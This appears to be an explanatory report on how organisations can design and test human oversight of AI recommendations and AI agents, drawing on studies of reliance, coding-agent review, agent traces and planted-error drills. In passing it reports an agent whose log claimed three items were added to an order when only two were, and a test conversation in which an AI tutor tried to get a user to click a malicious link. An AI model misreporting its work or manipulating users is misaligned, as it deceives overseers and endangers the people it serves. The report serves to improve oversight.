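Most organisations will probably let the original user decide again, because a second person is expensive. The user then tends to keep her own answer. Psychologists have long studied this in what Raees and Papangelis call a judge-advisor system, where a person answers, sees an adviser's answer and can then revise her own. For numerical answers, a common measure is

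weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a teacher would give an essay a 6, sees that the AI gives it an 8, and settles on 6.5. The teacher has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's grade, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0.5 would average the two grades, which is a sensible default if the teacher and the AI are equally good at grading. People usually give advice less weight than that, a habit called egocentric discounting.

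People may resist advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but see only the adviser's conclusion. They may also overrate their own judgement or dislike admitting a mistake. If the first explanation is right, showing the AI's reasons should help, but the explanations in *Beyond AI advice* did not consistently make people more willing to take advice or better at judging it.

Much of what is lost by having users decide again comes from their reluctance to switch. A user who was equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but had no bias towards rejecting it, would adopt about 58% of right advice and about 42% of wrong advice. That user would resolve about 20 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with 17 or 18 at the usual switching rates and 21 if a second person decided.

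A designer could try to reduce the bias by telling each user how her past disagreements with the AI turned out. The assessor in the example would learn that the AI was right in 17 of 29 disagreements. A colleague who is right on 90% of claims would learn that it was right in only about 9 of 22, so she should be slower to switch. Overall accuracy figures are less useful because they include the cases on which the user and the AI agreed. The organisation would need to know the right answers to enough disputed cases, and nobody seems to have tested whether such feedback reduces the bias.

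### What to show after the user has answered

The display can also affect whether users reconsider properly. Suppose the assessor with the kitchen-floor claim has decided to pay, but the AI would refuse because the policy does not cover slow leaks.

| Display | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|
| Full recommendation | "Refuse. The mould in photograph 4 suggests a slow leak." |
| Partial explanation | "Photograph 4 shows mould along the wall." |
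| Evidence for and against | "For paying: the plumber found a split pipe. Against: photograph 4 shows mould along the wall." |
| No advice | Nothing |

The software could show any of these only when the two answers differ, as in one of the face-matching experiments. In the insurance example with independent mistakes, the assessor would then not have to read advice on 71 claims in 100. But she would soon learn that no advice means the AI agrees with her, and might feel surer than she should. Someone should recheck a sample of the agreed cases.

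A partial explanation gives the user information without a recommendation, so she has to work out what it implies. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this as a way to make people think about the case and learn from it, but cites only one study in which it improved learning. The approach fails if the explanation reveals the recommendation. An assessor who has decided to pay and then sees only a photograph of mould can easily guess that the AI would refuse.

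In evaluative AI, a design proposed by Tim Miller, the person makes an initial decision and the AI then presents evidence for and against it. This could reduce discounting, because the assessor can weigh the AI's reasons against her own and does not have to accept its verdict. She can also choose a third option, such as asking the plumber how long the pipe had leaked.

A balanced display can make a one-sided case look close. If the AI has good grounds to be 98% sure that the leak was slow, a list with one item on each side hides that. The assessor can also use the evidence for paying as an excuse to keep her first answer. Marking the strongest evidence could reduce both problems, but the more clearly a display does this, the more it resembles a recommendation.

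When a decision has many options, rather than only two, the software can instead narrow the choice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) builds on earlier systems for classification tasks that limited experts' freedom to choose. Experts who used those systems were more accurate than either the experts or the AI alone, and they did not have to judge when to defer. For example, after a doctor has recorded a diagnosis, the software might show her three candidates. If hers is not among them, she knows that the AI disagrees, but she still has to choose.

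### Software that chooses the display

No single display is best for every user and every case, so Zana Buçinca and others trained a system to choose among them. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, announced the published study in 2026, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives the details. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should choose pilates and yoga over running and rope skipping. On each question, the system could

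- give no help,
- show an explanation without a recommendation,
- show a recommendation with an explanation, or
- show both only if the participant asked.

The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded their answers. They sorted the situations into 64 types, based on how much the participant enjoyed thinking, how well she had done at the start and on similar questions since, what the question was about, and whether the AI was right. To maximise accuracy, the system learned which kind of help had led to the most correct answers in each type of situation. The roughly 3,400 answers covered 256 combinations of situation and help, or about 13 answers each, so luck must have influenced some of the system's choices.

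The researchers then tested the system on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people were significantly more accurate with the system trained for accuracy than with any other kind of support, including a recommendation and explanation on every question. They sometimes outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. A version trained to help people learn produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who got less enjoyment from thinking.

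The accuracy result has a large caveat. On every question, the system had access to whether the AI was right, so it could learn to show good recommendations and hide bad ones, which no real decision aid can do reliably. Harvard SEAS describes this input as the AI's confidence, but the researchers write in the manuscript that they used the AI's actual correctness, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system would have to estimate correctness, and it would show its most harmful recommendations when the AI was confidently wrong. The experiments therefore show that the right display can help if the system can detect when the AI is wrong, but they don't show that current systems can do this well enough.

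The participants also saw any help alongside the question, without answering first. In a judge-first design, where users answer before seeing any help, the system could also check whether the user's answer matched the AI's. It could show nothing when the answers matched, evidence for both answers when they differed and the AI's confidence was low, and a full recommendation when they differed and the AI had a good record on similar cases. An organisation could start with fixed rules like these, which its staff can inspect, and train a system only after collecting enough of its own disputed cases.

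Letting users choose whether to see advice seems less promising. People who enjoyed thinking were more than twice as eager to request optional advice as those who did not, so a "show advice" button would do little to help many of the people who rarely stop to reconsider.

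## When the AI does the whole task

The designs described so far are for questions that the user could answer herself, such as whether to pay a claim. An AI agent instead carries out a whole task over many steps, such as writing a program, searching dozens of websites or drafting a report. The user then reviews the finished work.

A reviewer can't record her own answer first, because that would mean writing the program or report herself. Good answers can often look completely different from each other, so the ratios that count right and wrong switches no longer apply. The agent may also be better at the task than she is. An organisation can still plant errors, but to catch one the reviewer has to find the fault somewhere in the work, recognise it and get it fixed, rather than just reject a wrong answer.

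### Programmers who checked and still missed defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that reviewers can fail at any of these steps. They had 36 people, who all knew at least basic Python, oversee a coding agent on six short tasks, such as calculating members' bills. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two failed visibly, and two had a silent defect, meaning that they broke a written requirement but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run. The researchers had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions.

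Participants easily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They were usually unaware that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had done some checking beyond the required tests. The table shows where it broke down.

| What the participant did | Unfixed defects (of 43) |
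|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. The billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

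Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a program takes time, so finding the defect may partly explain the extra minutes. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

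After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised defects more often. This fits the idea that people learn from feedback on specific errors, but every participant received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants introduced errors into correct programs, which would help to show whether they had become more skilful or only more suspicious.

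A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, a planted error in an agent's work might keep a reviewer alert for little more than the next task.

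### Faster review and misplaced confidence

Agents usually produce a trace, a log of their steps that a reviewer can follow. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could use these traces to find errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser.

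In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, this was because the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the participants affected by this error noticed it.

The researchers then tried shorter summaries of the trace. People recognised 39% of wrong outputs when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that the agent carried out one of them badly.

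For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the outputs were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
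| Time to identify a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer good outputs. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain.

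The checklist may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A company that measured only review time and user confidence would have considered this interface a clear success.

### Substitutes for the first answer

A reviewer can't write the whole program first, but she can commit herself to something smaller before she sees the agent's work. For the billing program, she could do any of the following:

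| First judgement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write acceptance criteria, the conditions that the work must meet | "A refund reduces the member's balance." | She may forget a condition |
| Predict a result | "A $50 charge and a $50 refund leave a balance of $0." | Some work has no result she can predict |
| Solve one part | She calculates five members' bills by hand | The defect may affect only other bills |

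Neither the coding study nor the browser studies tested these substitutes. The best argument for acceptance criteria is that most of the missed coding defects survived because nobody tested the requirement they broke. However, participants already had written requirements and could reopen them at any time, so having a list is not enough. Each criterion should be specific enough to test. For instance, "refunds work correctly" is less useful than an example refund with the expected balance.

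The reviewer should write her criteria before she opens the work. If she writes them afterwards, she may think only of conditions that the work obviously meets. But she should be able to add criteria later, because people's wishes change as they learn what is possible. In the browser studies, some participants wanted extra dishes once they had seen a restaurant's menu. Another participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a website, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. The software can label late additions and keep the original list, so an auditor can tell a missed error from a change of mind.

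The reviewer should also decide whether the work meets each criterion, rather than leaving that to the agent. She can ask the agent to write the tests, but she needs to understand what they cover. One participant in the coding study asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that often break programs) without specifying any. A request like that leaves the agent to judge its own work, even though it looks like checking.

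Predictions work best for numbers. A manager who expects refunds of about $40,000 will probably investigate a report that gives $4,000, but she won't notice an error of $300. Her own estimate may also be wrong, so a surprising result should lead her to check the work rather than reject it.

Solving one part gives the organisation a small unaided baseline. The chance that this reveals a defect depends on which part she chooses. If a defect affects 10% of bills, five random bills have a 41% chance of including at least one wrong bill (1 − 0.9⁵), and 20 random bills have an 88% chance. She could improve her chances by choosing bills with refunds, cancellations or other features likely to cause errors. A few random bills are still worth including, in case the defect affects bills she did not suspect.

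### Questions about the AI's plan

Some agents show a plan before they start work, so the reviewer can correct a misunderstanding early. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forcing functions help people assess such plans. In the study, 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a fault: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps.

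After seeing the plan and draft, participants did one of four things, depending on their group:

- Assumptions: they picked a step and identified an assumption behind it.
- What if: they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both: they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- No prompt: they clicked "Proceed".

People in the assumptions group overlooked the fewest faults, and people in the what-if group overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

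In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group without a prompt. But the faulty plans also appeared easier to judge than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. The analysis may therefore have its signs reversed, in which case it would support the assumptions question.

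Participants rated the combination of both questions most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. As with the browser interface, users' opinions did not reliably indicate whether a design helped them.

Everyone in this experiment saw the draft before the questions appeared. In a design closer to judge-first, the software would ask about the plan's assumptions before the agent wrote anything. The aquarium customer might then notice that the plan assumed a daily ticket costs the same every day, and correct that assumption before the agent calculated the saving. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

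### Showing two answers or sharing the work

Another option is for the AI to do most of a task and leave the uncertain parts to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing people two possible answers. The study used questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. These ranged from questions about long reading passages to graduate-level science questions.

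Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the model split each question into about nine subtasks, and the participant answered those on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the partial answers into a final one. The table shows how often the final answer was right on 122 of the questions.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
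|---|---|---|
| Person without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Person sees the model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Person answers subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Only the increase from 43.5% to 60.9% was a significant improvement over working without help. People who saw two answers adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right, but also 61% of the time when it was wrong. They tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

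Delegating subtasks did not produce this lopsided pattern, but it also did not significantly improve accuracy in either column. Xu and colleagues suggest that participants relied less on the model because they could not see its answers to the subtasks. This is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper describes an interface that displayed those answers.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. Subtasks raised accuracy from 45% to 55% on questions that required looking up a chain of facts, and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories. On the graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Each figure comes from at most about 20 questions.

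Subtasks failed completely when people had to judge whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split this conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which covered the tutor's behaviour. A reviewer who solves only part of a task should therefore choose that part herself and still ask whether the whole does what she wanted.

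### Planting defects in an agent's work

The coding study also provides a useful pattern for planted defects. Investigators start with correct work and change it so that it breaks one written requirement but still passes the usual tests. They then write down the case that would reveal the defect. Here are four of the six silent defects:

| Program | Planted defect | Case that reveals it | Participants who fixed it |
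|---|---|---|---|
| Members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Class labels | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" in the final list | The same label in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 |
| Attendance lists | Drops members from all but one of their classes | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Room bookings | Merges back-to-back classes | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

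The researchers did not foresee this range of difficulty, despite running a pilot, so investigators should expect to adjust the defects they inject after the first few drills.

Investigators also need to decide whether the agent's account of its work should match the defective work. Ghosh and colleagues carried each fault in the plan over into the draft, to limit how complex the errors were. But real agents sometimes misreport their work. In the browser studies, one agent logged that it had added three items to an online order when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Investigators could plant some defects that show in the agent's account and others that don't, and report the results separately, since only the hidden ones require people to check the work itself.

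Recording how far each reviewer got in a drill is more useful than recording only a single catch rate. A reviewer who makes only general checks may need help writing acceptance criteria, while one who produces a result that reveals the fault but misreads it may need a clearer display or more training.

The usual precautions for planted errors apply, but defective code can spread faster than a wrong email draft because other programs may start to use it. The drill should run in a separate copy of the software, and the system should reveal the defect before anyone can add the code to the live version.

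### What the agent left out

Omissions are probably the hardest defects to plant well, because investigators must be able to show that the missing material belonged in the report. A reviewer who accepts a market report without a section on a small competitor may think that the competitor doesn't matter. Investigators should therefore delete only material that the brief or a professional standard clearly requires. They should also remove any traces of the deletion, such as a conclusion that refers to the missing section or a total that no longer matches the list above it.

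Omissions are also hard to notice, because reviewers must already know, or work out, what should be there. A false statement is easier to catch because they can check it against its source. A trace doesn't help much with omissions because it lists only what the agent did. When participants asked for every tuna appetiser on the recipe website, half of the ten results were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section. In the later study of the new interface, one participant said "I can't really check that" about the agent's search for information.

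The coding results suggest that some omissions are easier to catch than others. The billing program left out refunds, and most participants fixed it, perhaps because the brief mentioned refunds. The attendance program left people off class lists, and most participants missed the error. Neither the coding study nor the plan experiment compared omissions with other defects of similar importance, so the claim that omissions are the hardest to catch rests mainly on reasoning. The claim is still a good reason to write acceptance criteria first, because the reviewer can then compare the work with a list of what it must contain.

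A reviewer can also estimate how complete the agent's work is by doing a small search herself. Suppose she finds ten relevant court rulings without looking at the agent's report, and the report mentions eight of them. The report probably covers about 80% of the relevant rulings, although with only ten rulings the true figure could be from about 44% to 97%. The estimate also tends to be too high, because she and the agent are both likely to find the most prominent rulings.

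### Whether human review still adds accuracy

The case against human review is that people catch too few of a good AI's mistakes. In a study by Xu and colleagues, the model answered 68.9% of 952 questions correctly, while the majority answer among human participants was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain the study could not distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing would have reached only about 78%.

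As agents improve, reviewers also spend more time for each mistake they find. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers fix 39% of these mistakes, as in the coding study. If each review takes six minutes, reviewers spend 100 hours to fix about eight mistakes, or roughly 13 hours each. If they also spoil 1% of the correct work, they add about ten mistakes and leave the organisation worse off. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than 39% of the mistakes, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and a third of the programs in the coding study had silent defects, compared with 2% of the tasks here.

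The participants in the study by Xu and colleagues were not experts, however, and experts might correct more of the model's mistakes. People and the model also tended to make different mistakes. In one set of conversations, people were better at detecting social manipulation, and the model was better at detecting technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Jain and colleagues (2025), in which people and AI together checked facts better than either did alone, if people received the right kind of help.

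A reviewer can sometimes prove that work is wrong even if she could not have produced it. Someone who cannot write a billing program can still enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance is not zero. Her evidence is just as strong even if the agent is a better programmer than she is. This argument applies only where such tests exist, so it supports reviewing software more than, say, a long-term business strategy.

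Another reason to expect that review will remain necessary, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, is that users partly decide what counts as correct. For the aquarium tickets, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Even a more capable agent would not know where the family lives unless someone told it. However, a user could settle such matters before the agent starts, by answering its questions or stating her requirements. That would take her much less time than searching the finished work for every assumption she disagrees with.

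## Testing the whole design with its users

Judging first, giving reasons and practising on planted errors could help or hinder one another, so an organisation that plans to combine them should test the combination on its own staff and cases. In a hypothetical benefits office with 128 caseworkers, an AI recommends approving or refusing each claim, and a caseworker decides. If she rejects the recommendation, a senior colleague spends 20 minutes checking the claim. The AI is wrong on 2% of claims.

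The office randomly assigns 32 caseworkers to each of four versions of the software:

| Version | When the AI's recommendation appears | Feedback on planted errors during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Immediately | No |
| Judge-first | After she has recorded a decision and the main evidence for and against it | No |
| Feedback | Immediately | Yes |
| Combined | After she has recorded a decision and the main evidence for and against it | Yes |

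The trial uses archived claims, so no claimant can lose money, and two experts have confirmed the right decision on each. It has four stages:

1. Each caseworker decides 20 claims without the AI. This is the unaided baseline.
2. She decides 20 more with the AI's recommendation in view from the start, whichever version she will use later.
3. She practises on 20 claims in her assigned version. Four of the recommendations contain planted errors. In the feedback and combined versions, the software shows her each error as soon as she has decided.
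4. She decides 100 test claims, ten of them with planted errors. Nobody gets feedback until the trial ends.

Because this involves deception, the office tells staff beforehand that some of the advice will be deliberately wrong. Caseworkers who get no feedback see the same four practice errors as everyone else. Otherwise the feedback groups would see more errors, which could by itself make them more suspicious.

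All four versions also use the same test errors, because errors can vary in difficulty as much as the silent defects in the coding-agent study did. The office could prepare 40 wrong recommendations and give each caseworker ten, so that eight people using each version see every error.

The main result is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept in the test. The office can measure this in all four versions, but it can calculate the reliance ratios only in the two versions that collect a first answer.

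Each caseworker's baseline claims should include five from the pool of 40, different from the ones she will see in the test. Suppose caseworkers get 20% of these claims wrong without the AI, but accept 50% of the wrong recommendations in the plain version. The AI's influence is then 30 percentage points, and a version that cut acceptance to 35% would halve it.

### How many people the trial needs

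Suppose the office wants to detect exactly that fall, from 50% to 35%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power of the trial), and only a 5% chance of a significant result if the two versions are equally good (the significance level). The standard formula uses 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power:

decisions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

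Each version therefore needs 167 decisions on wrong advice, if every decision comes from a different person. Ten decisions by one caseworker contain less information than ten by different people, because some people are more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person accepts either everything or nothing. With m decisions per person, the office has to multiply the number of decisions by

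1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each caseworker gets ten wrong recommendations and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the office needs about 317 decisions per version, or 32 caseworkers. The next table shows how this number changes.

| Wrong recommendations per caseworker | Caseworkers per version, correlation 0.1 | Caseworkers per version, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 74 |
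| 10 | 32 | 62 |
| 20 | 25 | 56 |

Doubling the errors from 10 to 20 reduces the number of caseworkers needed per version by only seven and makes errors unrealistically common. The correlation matters more, so the office should estimate it in a pilot before fixing the size of the trial.

Planted errors make the trial feasible. If the office relied on the AI's natural errors, which occur in 2% of claims, it would need 167 ÷ 0.02 = 8,350 decisions per version. Allowing for the correlation raises that to nearly 16,000, or about 500 per caseworker. Experts would also have to check every claim to find out which recommendations were wrong.

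The trial would still take about 2,000 hours of staff time, more than one person's working year, because each of the 128 caseworkers would spend 16 hours on 160 claims at six minutes a claim. An office with 28 caseworkers could put seven in each version, but a trial that small could reliably detect only a fall in the error rate from 50% to about 20%. Because 20% is the unaided error rate in this example, a version would have to remove the AI's influence completely for the trial to find a benefit reliably. Small offices that use the same software would do better to run one trial together.

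Four versions also allow six pairwise comparisons, and the more of these the office makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance, so it should choose its main comparisons in advance. One sensible choice is to compare the 64 people who judge first with the 64 who do not, and the 64 who get feedback with the 64 who do not. Comparisons of that size can detect a fall from 50% to about 39%, but they cannot show whether judging first and getting feedback strengthen or weaken each other's effects. To detect a 15-point effect of that kind, the office would need about twice as many caseworkers in each version.

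### Good, mediocre and poor advice

A single average can hide what happens when the AI is badly wrong. Researchers at Ohio State University showed this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which is a good model for such tests. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about the patient. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

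Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, its annotations on the relevant data, both, or neither. The researchers chose cases on which the AI's performance ranged from strong to poor and analysed them separately.

The researchers' own account, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's press release, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), puts the figures at 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse. A drop of more than 100% presumably means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger.

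The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone, so the two should have complemented each other. But when the AI made a misleading prediction on an easy case, participants followed it and lost their advantage. Annotations that did not support the prediction hardly helped, because a solid red bar showing the AI's estimate outweighed everything else on the screen. Most participants were students, and experienced nurses might resist a bad prediction better. However, Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

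The average would have hidden much of this. As a rough illustration, if nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and the tenth worsened it by 108%, the average would still be a gain of about 43%.

The benefits office can copy the method by varying how wrong the advice is. For a valid claim, the AI might display a 95% chance of eligibility, an unhelpful 55%, or a badly misleading 5%. If half of the ten test errors are mild and half severe, the office can report each kind separately. But with only five errors of each kind per caseworker, the smallest fall it could detect would be from 50% to about 32%, rather than from 50% to 35%.

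### Weighing the results

Errors are far more common in the trial than in real work. This probably makes caseworkers more alert in all four versions, so the catch rates are likely to be too high. The office also has to recalculate the benefits and drawbacks for an AI that is wrong on 2% of claims. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Version | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Minutes per claim | Accepted errors per 10,000 claims | Needless referrals per 10,000 claims |
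|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 3% | 6 | 100 | 294 |
| Judge-first | 38% | 6% | 9 | 76 | 588 |
| Feedback | 42% | 4% | 6 | 84 | 392 |
| Combined | 35% | 8% | 9 | 70 | 784 |

The combined version catches the most errors, but it may not be the best choice. Feedback alone prevents 16 errors and adds 98 needless referrals, which take senior staff about 33 hours, or roughly two hours per error, plus the time for practice. Moving from feedback to the combined version prevents another 14 errors but adds 392 referrals and 500 hours of caseworkers' time, which together come to about 45 hours per error. The office might therefore train everyone with feedback and ask people to judge first only on claims where a mistake would be disastrous.

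The trial may be too small to show whether the design does more good than harm. At a 2% error rate, cutting acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35% prevents only three errors per 1,000 claims. If a needless referral were as bad as an accepted error, a rise in the rejection of right advice from 3.0% to 3.3% would cancel the gain. Detecting a rise that small would take about 53,000 decisions on right advice in each version. But if the office considers one accepted error as bad as 20 needless referrals, it can tolerate a rise from 3% to about 9%, which the trial is large enough to detect.

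### Cases that should skip the prompts

A prompt that delays an urgent decision can do more harm than the error it is meant to prevent. A family that needs an emergency payment tonight should not have to wait while a caseworker lists evidence against paying. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same exception. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes the option of asking people to decide before they see the system's advice, for tasks that are not time-sensitive.

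Prompts also add little when the caseworker can check the advice at a glance, as when it concerns whether the claimant signed the form, or when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. They are unlikely to help with questions that unaided caseworkers answer no better than chance. For those, the office should find someone with the right expertise or get more evidence.

A low-value claim can still have high stakes, since a small payment can decide whether someone eats that week. Refusals may deserve a prompt more often than approvals, because a refused claimant may not know how to appeal. The office should still plant errors in the routine claims that skip the prompts, or it will not learn whether skipping them was safe. For emergencies, it should use simulations instead.

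### What to watch after launch

The 128 caseworkers decide about 51,000 claims a month if each handles 20 a day. If the office adds one archived claim with a planted error for every 500 real ones, it gets about 100 planted errors a month. That sample is large enough to estimate an office-wide catch rate of 65% to within about nine percentage points, but far too small to judge individual caseworkers.

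| What to watch | Warning sign | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | It rises on planted errors, but audits find as many missed real errors as before | Staff have learned to recognise the tests |
| False alarms | Staff reject more right advice | The drills have made them suspicious of everything |
| Time per claim | Many first decisions take only a few seconds | Staff are guessing and waiting for the AI |
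| Reasons | The same phrases appear under very different claims | The software asks too often |
| Workarounds | Staff always enter "approve" first, or ask a chatbot for reasons | The prompt seems pointless or takes too long |

An experienced caseworker may recognise a simple claim immediately, so a quick decision isn't necessarily careless. The office can check by comparing the catch rates on quick and slow decisions. Software logs also don't record many workarounds, such as asking a colleague what the AI recommended, so someone should regularly sit with a few caseworkers and ask which steps they skip. If the office punishes honest answers, caseworkers will report fewer workarounds but keep using them.

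A high rate of agreement with the AI is also worth investigating. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Whether that rate is alarming depends on how often the system is wrong.

Someone must have the authority to act on these measurements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, a caseworker would correct one wrong recommendation, an analyst would notice that the AI had started to misread a new form, and a compliance officer could insist on a fix.

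People may also lose interest in checking if their checks seem to change nothing. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback mattered. New features for filtering conversations and sharing them with other tutors made the work more stimulating and sociable, but the tutors were still unsure whether their feedback had any effect. The project had used it to update the AI only once. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but a benefits office could easily avoid the same problem by telling caseworkers each month which of their corrections led to a change.

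### Stopping rules

The office should write its stopping rules before the trial begins. If it checks the results five times and stops as soon as a difference reaches the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. A single check halfway through with a much stricter threshold, such as 0.1%, is safer. The office should pause the trial immediately if a planted error enters a live claim or if the drills cause staff serious distress.

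The office also needs rules for after the launch. The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure human oversight but sets no thresholds, so the office has to choose its own. For example:

- If a planted error affects a real claimant, stop planting errors until someone has repaired the damage and found the cause.
- If the catch rate stays below 55% for two months in a row, have a second person check the kinds of claim where staff miss the most errors.
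- If staff reject more than 9% of right advice, suspend the drills and review the prompts.
- If colleagues can't match written reasons to the right claims better than chance, drop or redesign the justification prompt.
- If staff with the AI do worse than the unaided baseline on a representative sample of claims, switch the AI off.

Requiring two bad months in a row reduces false alarms. With 100 planted errors a month and a true catch rate of 65%, two consecutive results below 55% would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. If the true rate had fallen to 45%, the rule would trigger about 96% of the time.

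Correcting the AI's known errors is not enough reason to switch it back on. Morey and colleagues warn that testing always misses some weaknesses and that a patch can introduce new ones. They would focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. The office should therefore repeat a smaller version of the trial after any major update to the AI.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

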